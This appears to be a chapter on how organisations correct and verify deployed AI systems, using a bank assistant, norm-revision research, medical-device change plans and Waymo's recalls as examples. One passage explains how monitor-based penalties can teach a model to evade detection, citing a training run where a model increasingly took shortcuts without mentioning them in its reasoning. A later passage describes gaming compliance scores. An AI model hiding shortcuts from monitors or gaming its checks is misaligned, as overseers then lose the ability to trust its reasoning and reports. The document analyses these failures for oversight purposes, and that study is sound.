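The available changes differ in speed, how many people they reach and how easily the organisation can undo them. The times below are rough.

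| Change | Who makes it | Time to take effect | Reach | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating instruction | Deployer or provider | Minutes to hours | Conversations that carry the instruction | Delete the sentence |
| Output filter | Deployer or provider | Hours to days | Answers that pass through the filter | Switch it off |
| Access limit | Deployer or provider | Minutes to days | Chosen users, topics or tools | Lift it, though some users may have left |
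| Rollback | Whoever holds the old version, usually the provider | Hours to days | Everyone on the current version | Restore the newer version |
| Altered reward or training data | Provider | Weeks to months | Every deployer of the next model | Train again |
| Revised specification | Provider | Months, because it works through training | Future models | Easy on paper, slow in the model |
| Revised public rule | Legislature or regulator | Months to years | A whole industry | Pass another law |

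An operating instruction suits behaviour that someone can describe in a sentence and that does little harm if the instruction occasionally fails. OpenAI used one to stop Codex mentioning goblins while the model still had the habit. But a model may overlook an instruction in a long conversation or apply it too widely, as when Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude Code's final answers lowered their quality. Instructions also accumulate. After a year the bank may have forty of them and no record of which fault each one addressed, so it should note a reason and a review date beside each instruction it adds.

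A filter checks each answer before the customer sees it and blocks those that match a description of the unwanted behaviour. It is the better choice when a single bad answer would do real damage, because it doesn't rely on the model to follow the rule. Its weakness is that it also blocks good answers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers wrongly promise a refund, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the good answers. It will stop 95 bad answers and 999 good ones. Customers who get no reply to an ordinary question will blame the assistant, and staff will want to loosen the filter until it catches far fewer bad answers.

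Limiting access means restricting who can use a system, what they can ask about or which tools it can operate. This works well when the harm depends on one ability. If an assistant sometimes closes the wrong account, the bank can remove its ability to close accounts and leave everything else running. Limits on people are less reliable, because someone blocked for misuse may open another account, while an honest customer blocked by the same rule may give up.

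Rolling back an update makes sense when the update clearly introduced a fault, especially if nobody yet knows which part of it was responsible. A rollback requires a working copy of the earlier version, and it brings back that version's faults. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, it restored a model that its chief executive apparently considered too flattering. A rollback also doesn't fix a cause outside the model. If customers' AI agents have learned to extract refunds from the bank's assistant, they will try the same messages on the older version.

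Changing the reward signal or the training data is the only one of these measures that removes a tendency at its source, and it does so for every deployer at once. It is also the hardest to target, because a penalty discourages only the behaviour that a monitor detects. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a model 1 extra unit of reward, and the model loses 5 units each time the monitor detects it. The shortcut still increases the model's average reward if the monitor detects fewer than one in five uses. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of such incentives that training can then lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles, and that more training may make it better at evading the monitor.

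Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related failure in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant. The pressure reduced disclosure, and nothing in these figures suggests that it reduced the shortcuts. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have been worse off after the change, and might have mistaken it for a success.

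Revising the specification makes sense when the model behaves correctly and the specification is wrong, or when the specification doesn't cover a situation that many deployers will face. But a revision alone doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a company can misuse it to improve a compliance score. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 13% of the prompts in OpenAI's test against the Model Spec, and deleting the clauses it broke would have raised its score without changing any of its answers. Someone other than the team responsible for the score should therefore approve any revision that makes existing behaviour compliant.

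A public rule is worth the time it takes to make when any company that fixed the problem alone would lose business. If every bank's assistant makes it tiresome to close an account, the first bank to make it easy will lose customers to the others. A rule that applies to every bank removes that disadvantage. But legislators write rules for the behaviour they know about, which may have changed by the time the rule takes effect, and a badly drafted rule affects firms that never had the problem.

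These measures work best in sequence. The bank can limit a harmful behaviour within the hour, ask the provider to correct the training, and lift the limit once the correction arrives. Organisations often forget to lift the limit because the complaints have stopped by then.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All of this assumes that the organisation still controls the system. When a company serves a model from its own computers, it can change what every user gets by replacing the file. If it publishes the weights, each person who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the company. The company cannot correct those copies remotely, and it has no complete list of who has them.

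The company can take down its download page and publish a better version of the model, and hosting services may agree to drop the old one. People who prefer the old version can keep running and sharing it. Common open licences such as Apache 2.0 grant permission irrevocably, so the company usually cannot withdraw the legal right to use the model. Even if it could, it would have to find the copies. A new release also doesn't change the modified versions that users have made.

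Filters don't help much, because they normally run as separate software around the model, and whoever runs the copy can leave them out. Users can also train refusals out of the weights, often at low cost.

Developers of open-weight models need to decide whether unplanned behaviour stays before release, because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A developer can serve the model from its own computers for some months, watch for unplanned behaviour while it can still correct it, and then publish the weights. This won't reveal everything, since people do things with a private copy that they would not do on a company's server. When the behaviour is useful, permanence protects users, because the developer can't remove it from their copies.

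### Keeping a good behaviour

Organisations usually have no procedure for keeping useful behaviour that nobody planned, although they have elaborate ones for removing faults. The refund tip could disappear with the provider's next model, and no test would detect the loss because none covers refunds. Complaints about fees might then climb from 38 a week back to 50, and the complaints team would look for the cause in the fees rather than in the new model.

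The main problem with leaving a useful behaviour unwritten is that nobody knows there is anything to preserve. The assistant's habit of warning customers about scams is a more serious case. An engineer asked to shorten the answers could cut the warnings as padding and record an improvement. New staff can't learn from a behaviour that nobody has described, and the bank can't ask a competing supplier to match it. Customers may also rely on the warnings and take their absence as a sign that a message is genuine.

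The bank has four ways to keep a behaviour, and they require increasing commitment.

It can tolerate the behaviour, which means recording that it exists and that someone has allowed it, without promising that it will continue. This is enough for mild habits such as restating the customer's question. A note in Duarte's log takes almost no effort and saves the next analyst from repeating the investigation.

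If people disagree about a behaviour, the bank can make it optional. Some users loved GPT-4o's warmth and others found it cloying, so a tone control serves both groups better than a single tone for everyone. The default still matters a great deal, since many people never open the settings. Training an optional style can also affect users who didn't choose it. OpenAI trained its Nerdy style for people who had selected it, but the style's references to goblins also appeared in other users' conversations.

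Testing for a behaviour is the easiest way to guard against losing it by accident. The tip appears in about 40% of answers about overdraft fees, so in 200 such answers the bank should expect about 80 tips, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 7. It could put 200 old questions about overdraft fees to every new model and investigate if the tip appears fewer than 66 times. An unchanged model would fail this test about one time in 50. If the true rate had fallen to 30%, the test would detect the drop about four times in five. A failed test need not block the new model, but someone would have to decide whether losing the tip is acceptable.

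The strongest way to protect the behaviour is to write it into the rules, meaning the bank's instructions or a provider's specification. However, this also changes the behaviour. If the instructions told the assistant to mention refunds in every answer about overdraft fees, the share of customers who see the tip would rise from 40% to nearly 100%. If refund requests rose in proportion, the 10 extra requests a day would become 25, or 175 a week. With staff granting 60% of them at an average of €30, the cost would be €3,150 a week, above the €2,500 at which the appeal panel told Haddad to reconsider.

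Haddad can therefore add one of two sentences. "If you mention refunds, say that staff may refuse" carries out her decision without changing how often refunds are mentioned. "Always mention that customers may ask for a refund, and that staff may refuse" is fairer, because chance would no longer determine who hears about refunds, but it would probably breach the panel's limit within weeks. She adds the conditional sentence now and protects the tip with the test. She takes the forecast for the fuller version to the panel, because it would be wrong to adopt that version quietly as a change of wording.

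A written rule can also make a good behaviour worse. The scam warnings are useful because the assistant gives them when something looks suspicious. If it had to give one whenever a customer mentioned a payment, customers would soon learn to skip the warning. Askell and Carlsmith's preference for judgement over rules is persuasive here. The bank should write down what the warnings are for, with a few examples of when they helped, and let the assistant decide when to give one.

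### Who revises an AI company's specification

A behaviour that matters to many deployers belongs in the provider's specification. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish and revise their specifications, but the two texts need different kinds of revision.

OpenAI's Model Spec consists largely of separate clauses with examples, so the company can add one about a newly discovered behaviour, write prompts that test it, and see whether the next model complies. OpenAI usually updates the text before its models follow it, so deployers cannot assume that the current model complies with a new clause. The company's staff draft and approve the revisions. Outsiders can send comments, and the company's 2025 consultation led to some changes. OpenAI publishes dated versions with a record of changes.

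Anthropic's constitution explains its reasons at length and contains few fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith expect to revise it as the company's understanding improves, and they describe asking Claude models for feedback on the text. A model may well notice a contradiction or a badly explained passage. Its approval is less informative because the company trained it on the document, and Askell and Carlsmith say they do not treat its endorsement as strong evidence that they got things right. A change to a reason is also harder to test than a change to a rule. Revising a paragraph about honesty might affect medical advice, fiction and customer service in different ways, and a short list of prompts would not cover all of them.

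A bank or a customer can ask either company for a clause about discretionary refunds, but the provider decides whether to add it. Outsiders could judge these decisions more easily if the company stated, with each published revision, what behaviour prompted it, who asked for it, and which models were trained on the new text. A reader who sees only the old and new wording can't tell whether the company corrected its model or rewrote the rule to allow what the model was already doing.

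### Revising norms while the system runs

Companies revise specifications by argument and consultation. Researchers studying populations of software agents have tried instead to base revisions on records of the system's behaviour. Because agents can break norms, the researchers can compare what happens when agents obey a norm with what happens when they don't.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) starts with the example of a road 10 kilometres long. Its designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it, but has set a speed limit of 15 km/h with a fine of €10,000. A car that obeys the limit takes at least 40 minutes and so cannot meet the goal. Better enforcement would therefore make more cars take too long.

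The designer can relax the norm by replacing it with one that forbids less. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the journey to 30 minutes. The designer could also apply the old limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road. Strengthening a norm means forbidding more. To reduce noise, for example, the designer could extend a road's 50 km/h limit to the streets around it. Any other replacement is an alteration, such as giving the right of way on a narrow road to cars coming from the other end.

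The fine can be changed separately from the limit. A €5 fine for exceeding 15 km/h would meet the goal by leading more drivers to break the limit, but it would also teach them that the road's rules are not serious. It is better to relax the limit openly.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, turn these ideas into a procedure that runs while the system operates:

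1. Software records whether agents obey each norm, whether the system meets its goals, and the context, such as the time of day and the weather.
2. It estimates how likely the system is to meet its goals when agents obey a norm, when they break it, and when the norm is switched off. It stores these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each arrow carries probabilities.
3. When the estimates have settled and the goals are still not met often enough, it picks out the context with the most failures.
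4. It works out whether the failures in that context more probably occurred with agents obeying the norm or breaking it.
5. It chooses the kind of revision that the estimates favour, puts the closest available set of norms into force, and starts recording again.

The fifth step is a short series of comparisons. If the system does better with the norm switched off, the software disables or relaxes it. If the norm is worth having but the system does better when agents break it, the software relaxes it to permit the useful violations. If the system does better when agents obey the norm, the software compares the causes of failure. If failures mostly occur when agents violate the norm, it needs to be stricter or different. Failures that occur despite obedience suggest that the norm is either not the problem or not strong enough.

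Suppose a city requires self-driving cars to follow routes from a central service, and wants average journeys below a certain time. On days when most cars obey, the city meets its goal 60% of the time. On days when most don't, it meets the goal 80% of the time. If cars mostly obey on 70% of days, the overall rate is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66

and obedient days account for 0.28/(0.28 + 0.06), or 82%, of the failures. If the city met its goal on 85% of days with the norm switched off, it should disable or relax the norm. If it met the goal on only 55% of such days, the norm is doing some good, but the city should still relax it, perhaps by letting cars leave the suggested route when they meet a queue.

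Now suppose the city meets its goal on 90% of the days when cars obey and 40% of the days when they don't, and that they obey on half of all days. The overall rate is 65%, but days with violations account for 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, of the failures, which is a reason for stronger enforcement. If a higher fine raised obedience to 90% of days and nothing else changed, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 85%. The overall rates alone, 66% and 65%, would give no reason to treat the two cities differently.

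The danger in this reasoning is confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both obedience and success. The first city's figures could come from 1,000 days like these:

| | Cars mostly obey | Cars mostly disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | Goal met on 90 of 100 (90%) | Goal met on 215 of 250 (86%) |
| Busy days | Goal met on 330 of 600 (55%) | Goal met on 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All days | Goal met on 420 of 700 (60%) | Goal met on 240 of 300 (80%) |

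Obeying the central service helps on both quiet and busy days. It appears harmful overall only because cars tend to ignore the service when the roads are empty, which is when the city usually meets its goal anyway. Relaxing the norm would make journeys slower.

The network of Dell'Anna and colleagues makes its comparisons within each recorded context, so it would avoid this mistake if someone had recorded how busy the roads were. It can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. It learns correlations, so the only dependable protection is to vary the norm deliberately, for instance by relaxing it on randomly chosen days.

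#### How well it worked

To test the procedure, Dell'Anna and colleagues simulated traffic in the German city of Eichstätt, with 450 streets and 1,200 junctions. The simulation had 600 cars by day and 300 by night, and extreme weather reduced the maximum speed by 25%. A tenth of the cars used a central navigation service. The city wanted journeys to take less than 2.5 times the ideal time on average, and fewer than four accidents a day.

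The software could require these cars to follow an adaptive or a fixed navigation service, and could require adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority signs at junctions. It could also leave either or both unregulated, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 sets of norms. With four contexts (day or night, in normal or extreme weather), it could assign a set to each context in 12⁴ = 20,736 ways. The experiment covered 84 of these assignments, using each in turn as the starting point.

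Dell'Anna and colleagues compared two versions of their procedure with three searches that tried nearby sets of norms without considering how well the existing norms had worked. The table shows the average number of steps each group took to find an acceptable set.

| Required chance of meeting the goals | Acceptable arrangements, out of 84 | Steps using the record | Steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
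| 37% | 15 | 1.9 | 15.5 |
| 40% | 8 | 8.5 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 72.3 | 77.1 |

The record was very useful for finding a moderately good arrangement but nearly useless for finding the best ones. The two best differed a good deal from the rest, so a search that moved to similar arrangements took a long time to reach them. Even these two gave only about a 54% chance of meeting the goals. In a simulation, 72 revisions took only computing time, but a real city would have to keep each new set of norms in force until the figures settled, and drivers would face dozens of rule changes.

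The procedure is less ready for use on AI models than on traffic. It assumes a monitor that never misses a violation, and its probability tables grow exponentially with the number of norms. Five norms with three possible states each, in four contexts, give 972 combinations. Twenty norms would give almost 14 billion, and OpenAI's test of its Model Spec covered 225 clauses.

The software also chooses from a list that people have prepared, so it can't propose a norm that nobody thought of. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) instead used a method that writes revised norms from logged behaviour, and they tested it in a traffic simulator. But *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding the smallest revision that fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large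 case quickly.

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, object to central revision because the whole system stops adapting if the reviser fails or loses contact. They instead have simulated vehicles at a junction learn from experience which should go first. Each vehicle also compares its total delay with the other's, and a vehicle with the right of way gradually learns to give it up if the other has waited much longer. In the simulations, this increased the total benefit and distributed it more fairly. The method depends on vehicles truthfully reporting their waiting times to one another. It also leaves nobody to explain why a norm changed, which would be a bigger problem in a bank than at a junction.

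The comparison in the second step is the useful part of this research for the bank. Before Haddad tightens an instruction that the assistant often breaks, her analysts should check whether customers fare better when the assistant breaks it. If so, the instruction may be wrong. The analysts should make the comparison separately for simple and difficult questions, because the assistant probably breaks its instructions more often on the difficult ones.

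### Approving changes in advance

Where a mistake could injure someone, a regulator may want to examine every change before users receive it. This protects people from a bad correction but leaves the original fault in place during the examination. Medical device regulators have found a way to do part of the examination earlier.

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

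- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the way users will receive the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Suppose a hospital uses software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient deteriorates. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it catches at least as many real emergencies as before on a fixed set of test cases. A retrained version that misses more emergencies fails the protocol, and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to turn the alarm into a tool for diagnosing heart disease, because the device has to keep its intended use.

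The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result through its definition of substantial modification. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

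The provider of the bank's loan tool could therefore document a plan to retrain the tool every quarter on new repayment data, with limits on its error rates for different groups of applicants. Retraining that kept the tool within those limits would need no new assessment. If the bank retrained the tool itself and the change amounted to a substantial modification, the Act would treat the bank as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Haddad's staff should ask a lawyer before adjusting anything beyond the settings the provider documented.

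The European version gets less outside scrutiny than the American one. An FDA reviewer reads the plan before the manufacturer can use it. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do its own conformity assessment, so the company that wants to make the changes also decides whether it foresaw them properly. An authority can examine the documentation later, but usually only after something draws its attention.

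Advance approval is also limited for emergent behaviour, because nobody can list corrections for behaviour they haven't imagined. A plan can still permit certain kinds of response, such as returning to the last approved version or retraining to restore a measure that has slipped, whatever caused the problem. It could not sensibly permit every change the provider considers an improvement, because the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have qualified.

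How much scrutiny a correction deserves depends on what the delay costs. Let D be the daily cost of leaving the fault alone, T the length of the review in days, q the chance that the review catches a flaw in the correction, and L the damage that flaw would have done. The review is worth its delay when

qL > DT

Fast, reversible measures can reduce the cost of waiting while a lasting change is reviewed. Suppose the assistant is wrongly promising refunds, which costs customers €500 a day, and reviewing the new instruction takes five days. The delay costs €2,500. If the review has a one in ten chance of catching a flaw that would cost €20,000, it saves €2,000 on average, so the bank should skip it. But if the bank first sends questions about overdraft fees to human staff, at an extra cost of €100 a day, the delay costs only €500 and the review is well worth doing.

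The bank can use the same principle without a regulator. Haddad approves a short list of changes that Duarte's team may make on its own: restoring an earlier instruction, rewording one without changing its meaning, and switching on a filter that the bank has already tested. The team logs each change the same day. Any change to what the assistant tells customers about money goes to Haddad first.

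## Checking that the change worked

The engineer who adds Haddad's sentence to the assistant's instructions tries five questions about overdraft fees. All five answers mention refunds and warn that staff may refuse, so he closes the ticket. Five good answers are weak evidence, because a model that left out the warning 45% of the time would still pass his test about one time in 20.

### Five checks, in order

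Before making the change, the bank writes down what would count as success, when it will measure the result and who will do the counting. Haddad might require the warning in at least 98% of answers that mention refunds, based on 500 masked answers that Duarte's analysts draw at random two weeks after the change. Without a written target, she might settle for 93%. The target should also describe what customers receive, because "the instruction is in place" would be true even if the model ignored the instruction.

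Next, the bank compares the result with a group that did not get the change, because companies tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and such problems often ease without help. Suppose the bank adds the new instruction to a random half of conversations, and complaints about refused refunds in that half fall from 50 a month to 38. If complaints in the other half fall from 50 to 45, the instruction accounts for about 7 of the 12 fewer complaints. This comparison is acceptable because a customer who misses the warning is only disappointed. It would not be acceptable to leave half a fleet of cars driving past stopped school buses to get a comparison. In that case, a company can replay recorded encounters through the old and new software.

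The third check is to look for the behaviour in new forms. The assistant could write that staff may refuse "but rarely do", which satisfies the instruction but misleads the customer, since staff refuse 40% of requests. OpenAI's goblins came back in a model that had never had the Nerdy setting. The analysts should look for any answer that would leave a customer expecting a refund, whatever its wording.

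Then the bank checks that the assistant has kept its useful behaviour. The easiest way to obey "If you mention refunds, say that staff may refuse" is to stop mentioning refunds. The assistant would then score 100% for compliance because it no longer gave the tip that Haddad decided to keep. The bank's test of 200 old questions would show that the tip was missing.

Finally, somebody sets a date for review. Haddad chose six months, but the review should happen sooner if there is a new model. A named person should be responsible for meeting the date, and missing it should have a consequence, such as an automatic notice to the audit committee.

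### How many clean cases are enough

Two weeks of checking suits a missing warning. A false promise of a refund does more harm, so the bank may want to show that it happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers about overdraft fees. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean cases. The exact figure is

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,572

A test that turns up a few cases can still support the same claim, but it has to be larger.

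| False promises found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

The bank must choose its row before the test starts. An analyst who extends the test whenever a false promise appears gets several chances to pass, and the real confidence drops below 95%. If reviewers miss one false promise in five, the figure in the first row becomes 375,000.

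An assistant that gives 500 answers about overdraft fees a day will take 600 days to give 300,000, and the provider will probably have replaced the model by then. In six days, the bank can show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it needs a much lower rate, it should make the harm impossible in code or block it with a filter, and admit that observation alone has not established that rate.

### Waymo and the school buses

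Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has an unusually full public record of corrections and what followed them. American companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls usually mean new software or new limits on where the cars may drive.

In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, the old feature and the new prediction method sometimes caused a car waiting for a school bus to classify itself as in the way and move on.

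Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, although the company only later recognised it as the first. That month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October.

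On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent software fix, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The company's Safety Board then looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and on 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix without describing the test or the pass mark.

That omission mattered because Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed about what counted as success. Waymo said the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The district wanted the cars to obey the law every time. Cameras on its buses had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, and according to Education Week (2026), the district said they had continued after the recall.

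One of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly on 12 January and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Checking whether cars passed stopped buses would have caught this violation, but checking whether the software still classified the car as blocking the bus would have missed it.

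Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, so a standard of "better than human drivers" would have been very easy to meet in that case.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The behaviour had therefore continued, but the fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 15 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most would have come later, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%.

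Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the regulator has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to see the violation and issue a ticket. A better measure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, counted from both the cars' logs and the buses' cameras.

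The company should also check what the fix did to the older feature. Cars that used to make way for buses might now block them, and nobody will notice unless someone counts those cases too.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway roadworks recurred twice in 2026 after corrections. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane, and the committee restricted freeway driving again.

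According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Safety Board asked on 1 June for more data on how the cars performed around construction zones, and a week later decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The report doesn't state what result the company required before the cars returned. The nine days between those dates would have been too short to learn much from driving on the road, since the April and May clusters were 29 days apart.

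*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall documents list eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. If there were no such events over the summer, a single review three months after the June fix would have approved it. The company needed repeated reviews, and a rule that any new event would trigger one early.

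On 11 November, before the company's next review, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order followed two recent incidents. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. (Some accounts date the closure to 5 November, but KQED's report and the recall documents suggest the 9th.) The DMV stressed that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective action in response to the May events.

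*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned people directing traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed an officer's directions and then collided after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy on 30 November, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

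| Problem | Who detected it | Who decided | What evidence they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, Atlanta television, Austin's bus cameras | Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered the fix; its Safety Board ordered the recall | Waymo's own validation and a comparison with human drivers |
| School buses, after the fix | Austin's bus cameras | NHTSA opened a recall query | Whether the fix was adequate, and the causes of later incidents |
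| Freeways, April and May 2026 | Waymo's report doesn't state | The same two Waymo bodies | Root causes, and performance data from construction zones |
| Freeways, autumn 2026 | Waymo's count of events; a widely shared video of the traffic break | The California DMV, then Waymo for other states | Proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards |

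The last entry comes from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, which also reports that the DMV has given no timeline. "Reliably" still needs a numerical threshold. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 closed-lane encounters without a failure. Test-track encounters would count only if they resembled real ones, including gaps between cones wide enough for a car.

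An interim restriction also needs a follow-up, because it removes the pressure to find a lasting remedy. After one of its cars entered a flooded road on 20 April, Waymo kept its fleet from driving on roads or in weather with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

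### What a crash average leaves out

Waymo's overall safety figures were good throughout this period. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. None of the eleven closed-lane events that autumn caused a collision, so they did not affect either figure, and even 1,100 such events without a collision would not have done so.

Even a crash in a closed lane would barely change the overall reduction in crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars had 90 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 500, a reduction of 82%. If a car then hit a worker in a closed lane, the total would rise to 91 and the reduction would fall to 81.8%. An average combines every kind of driving, so large gains at ordinary junctions can hide a failure in a rare setting. It also doesn't show who bears the risk, which in closed lanes is mostly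 road workers.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a similar distinction when he announced the school-bus recall. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), he cites 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and adds that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

The average does matter when deciding how wide a restriction should be. If the cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking them off every road could cause more injuries than it prevents. California's order applied to freeways, where the fault was, and did not restrict rides on city streets.

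To judge a particular correction, a company has to count how often the behaviour occurs, including the times when nobody gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely record near misses, but that AI has no widely used equivalent. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For checking a correction, it should count as many, because merging the repeats would hide the recurrence.

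### A record that someone else can reopen

In two years, Haddad may have left the bank, and the provider will have withdrawn the model she judged. Her successor will need to know what she decided and what would justify changing it.

| Item | What the record of the refund tip contains | What a successor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Masked examples, the share of answers affected and the model version | Recognise the tip if it returns in other words |
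| Evidence | Duarte's assessment, with the searches and raw counts behind each figure | Repeat the count |
| Decider | Haddad, and the appeal panel that added a cost limit | Find out who may change the decision |
| Reasons | The tip is true, and 168 of the 200 customers asked wanted to keep it | See whether a reason no longer holds |
| Dissent | The head of finance expects the cost to grow as word spreads | Compare her prediction with the refunds since |
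| Change | The exact sentence, its date and the wording it replaced | Undo it |
| Review | Six months, or sooner if extra refunds exceed €2,500 a week for four weeks or one of Duarte's conditions is met | Reopen the matter without having to argue for it |

Dissent is the entry people are most likely to leave out of the file, since a unanimous file looks tidier. It is also one of the most useful entries, because the person who lost the argument has often described how the decision could fail.

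Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical context (such as what users and agents did and how permissions changed) and organisational context (such as design changes, safeguards and how someone gave approval). With both, an investigator can tell a faulty model from a faulty procedure. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the car's log would show that it stopped and asked a question. Investigators would also need the remote assistant's training and instructions to understand why the assistant answered wrongly.

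Waymo's recall reports cover the behaviour, the dates, the committees and the remedy well. They include no dissent, measure of success or review date, so a reader of the June report could not tell what result would have made the company take its cars off freeways again.

People should add dated entries to such a record and never overwrite earlier ones. Otherwise a target can drop from 98% to 93% without anyone noticing.

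### Internal review and outside audit

Duarte's team works with the people whose decisions it checks, and after a year its members may stop noticing habits that a newcomer would notice. An outside auditor is more likely to notice them but sees the system only briefly, so the bank needs both kinds of review. Large AI developers will too once Illinois's audit duty begins.

An auditor can check whether the bank wrote its target before it saw the result, whether the figures in a decision record match the logs, and whether the off switch works. An auditor can also estimate how much the monitor misses. Suppose Duarte's log for the quarter contains 90 false promises of refunds. The auditors search a random sample of conversations without seeing her log and find 40 false promises, 30 of which are already in it. Her team therefore seems to catch about 75% of them, which implies that there were 120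 in all and that her team missed 30. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The true number is probably higher than 120, because both searches tend to miss false promises that are hard to spot.

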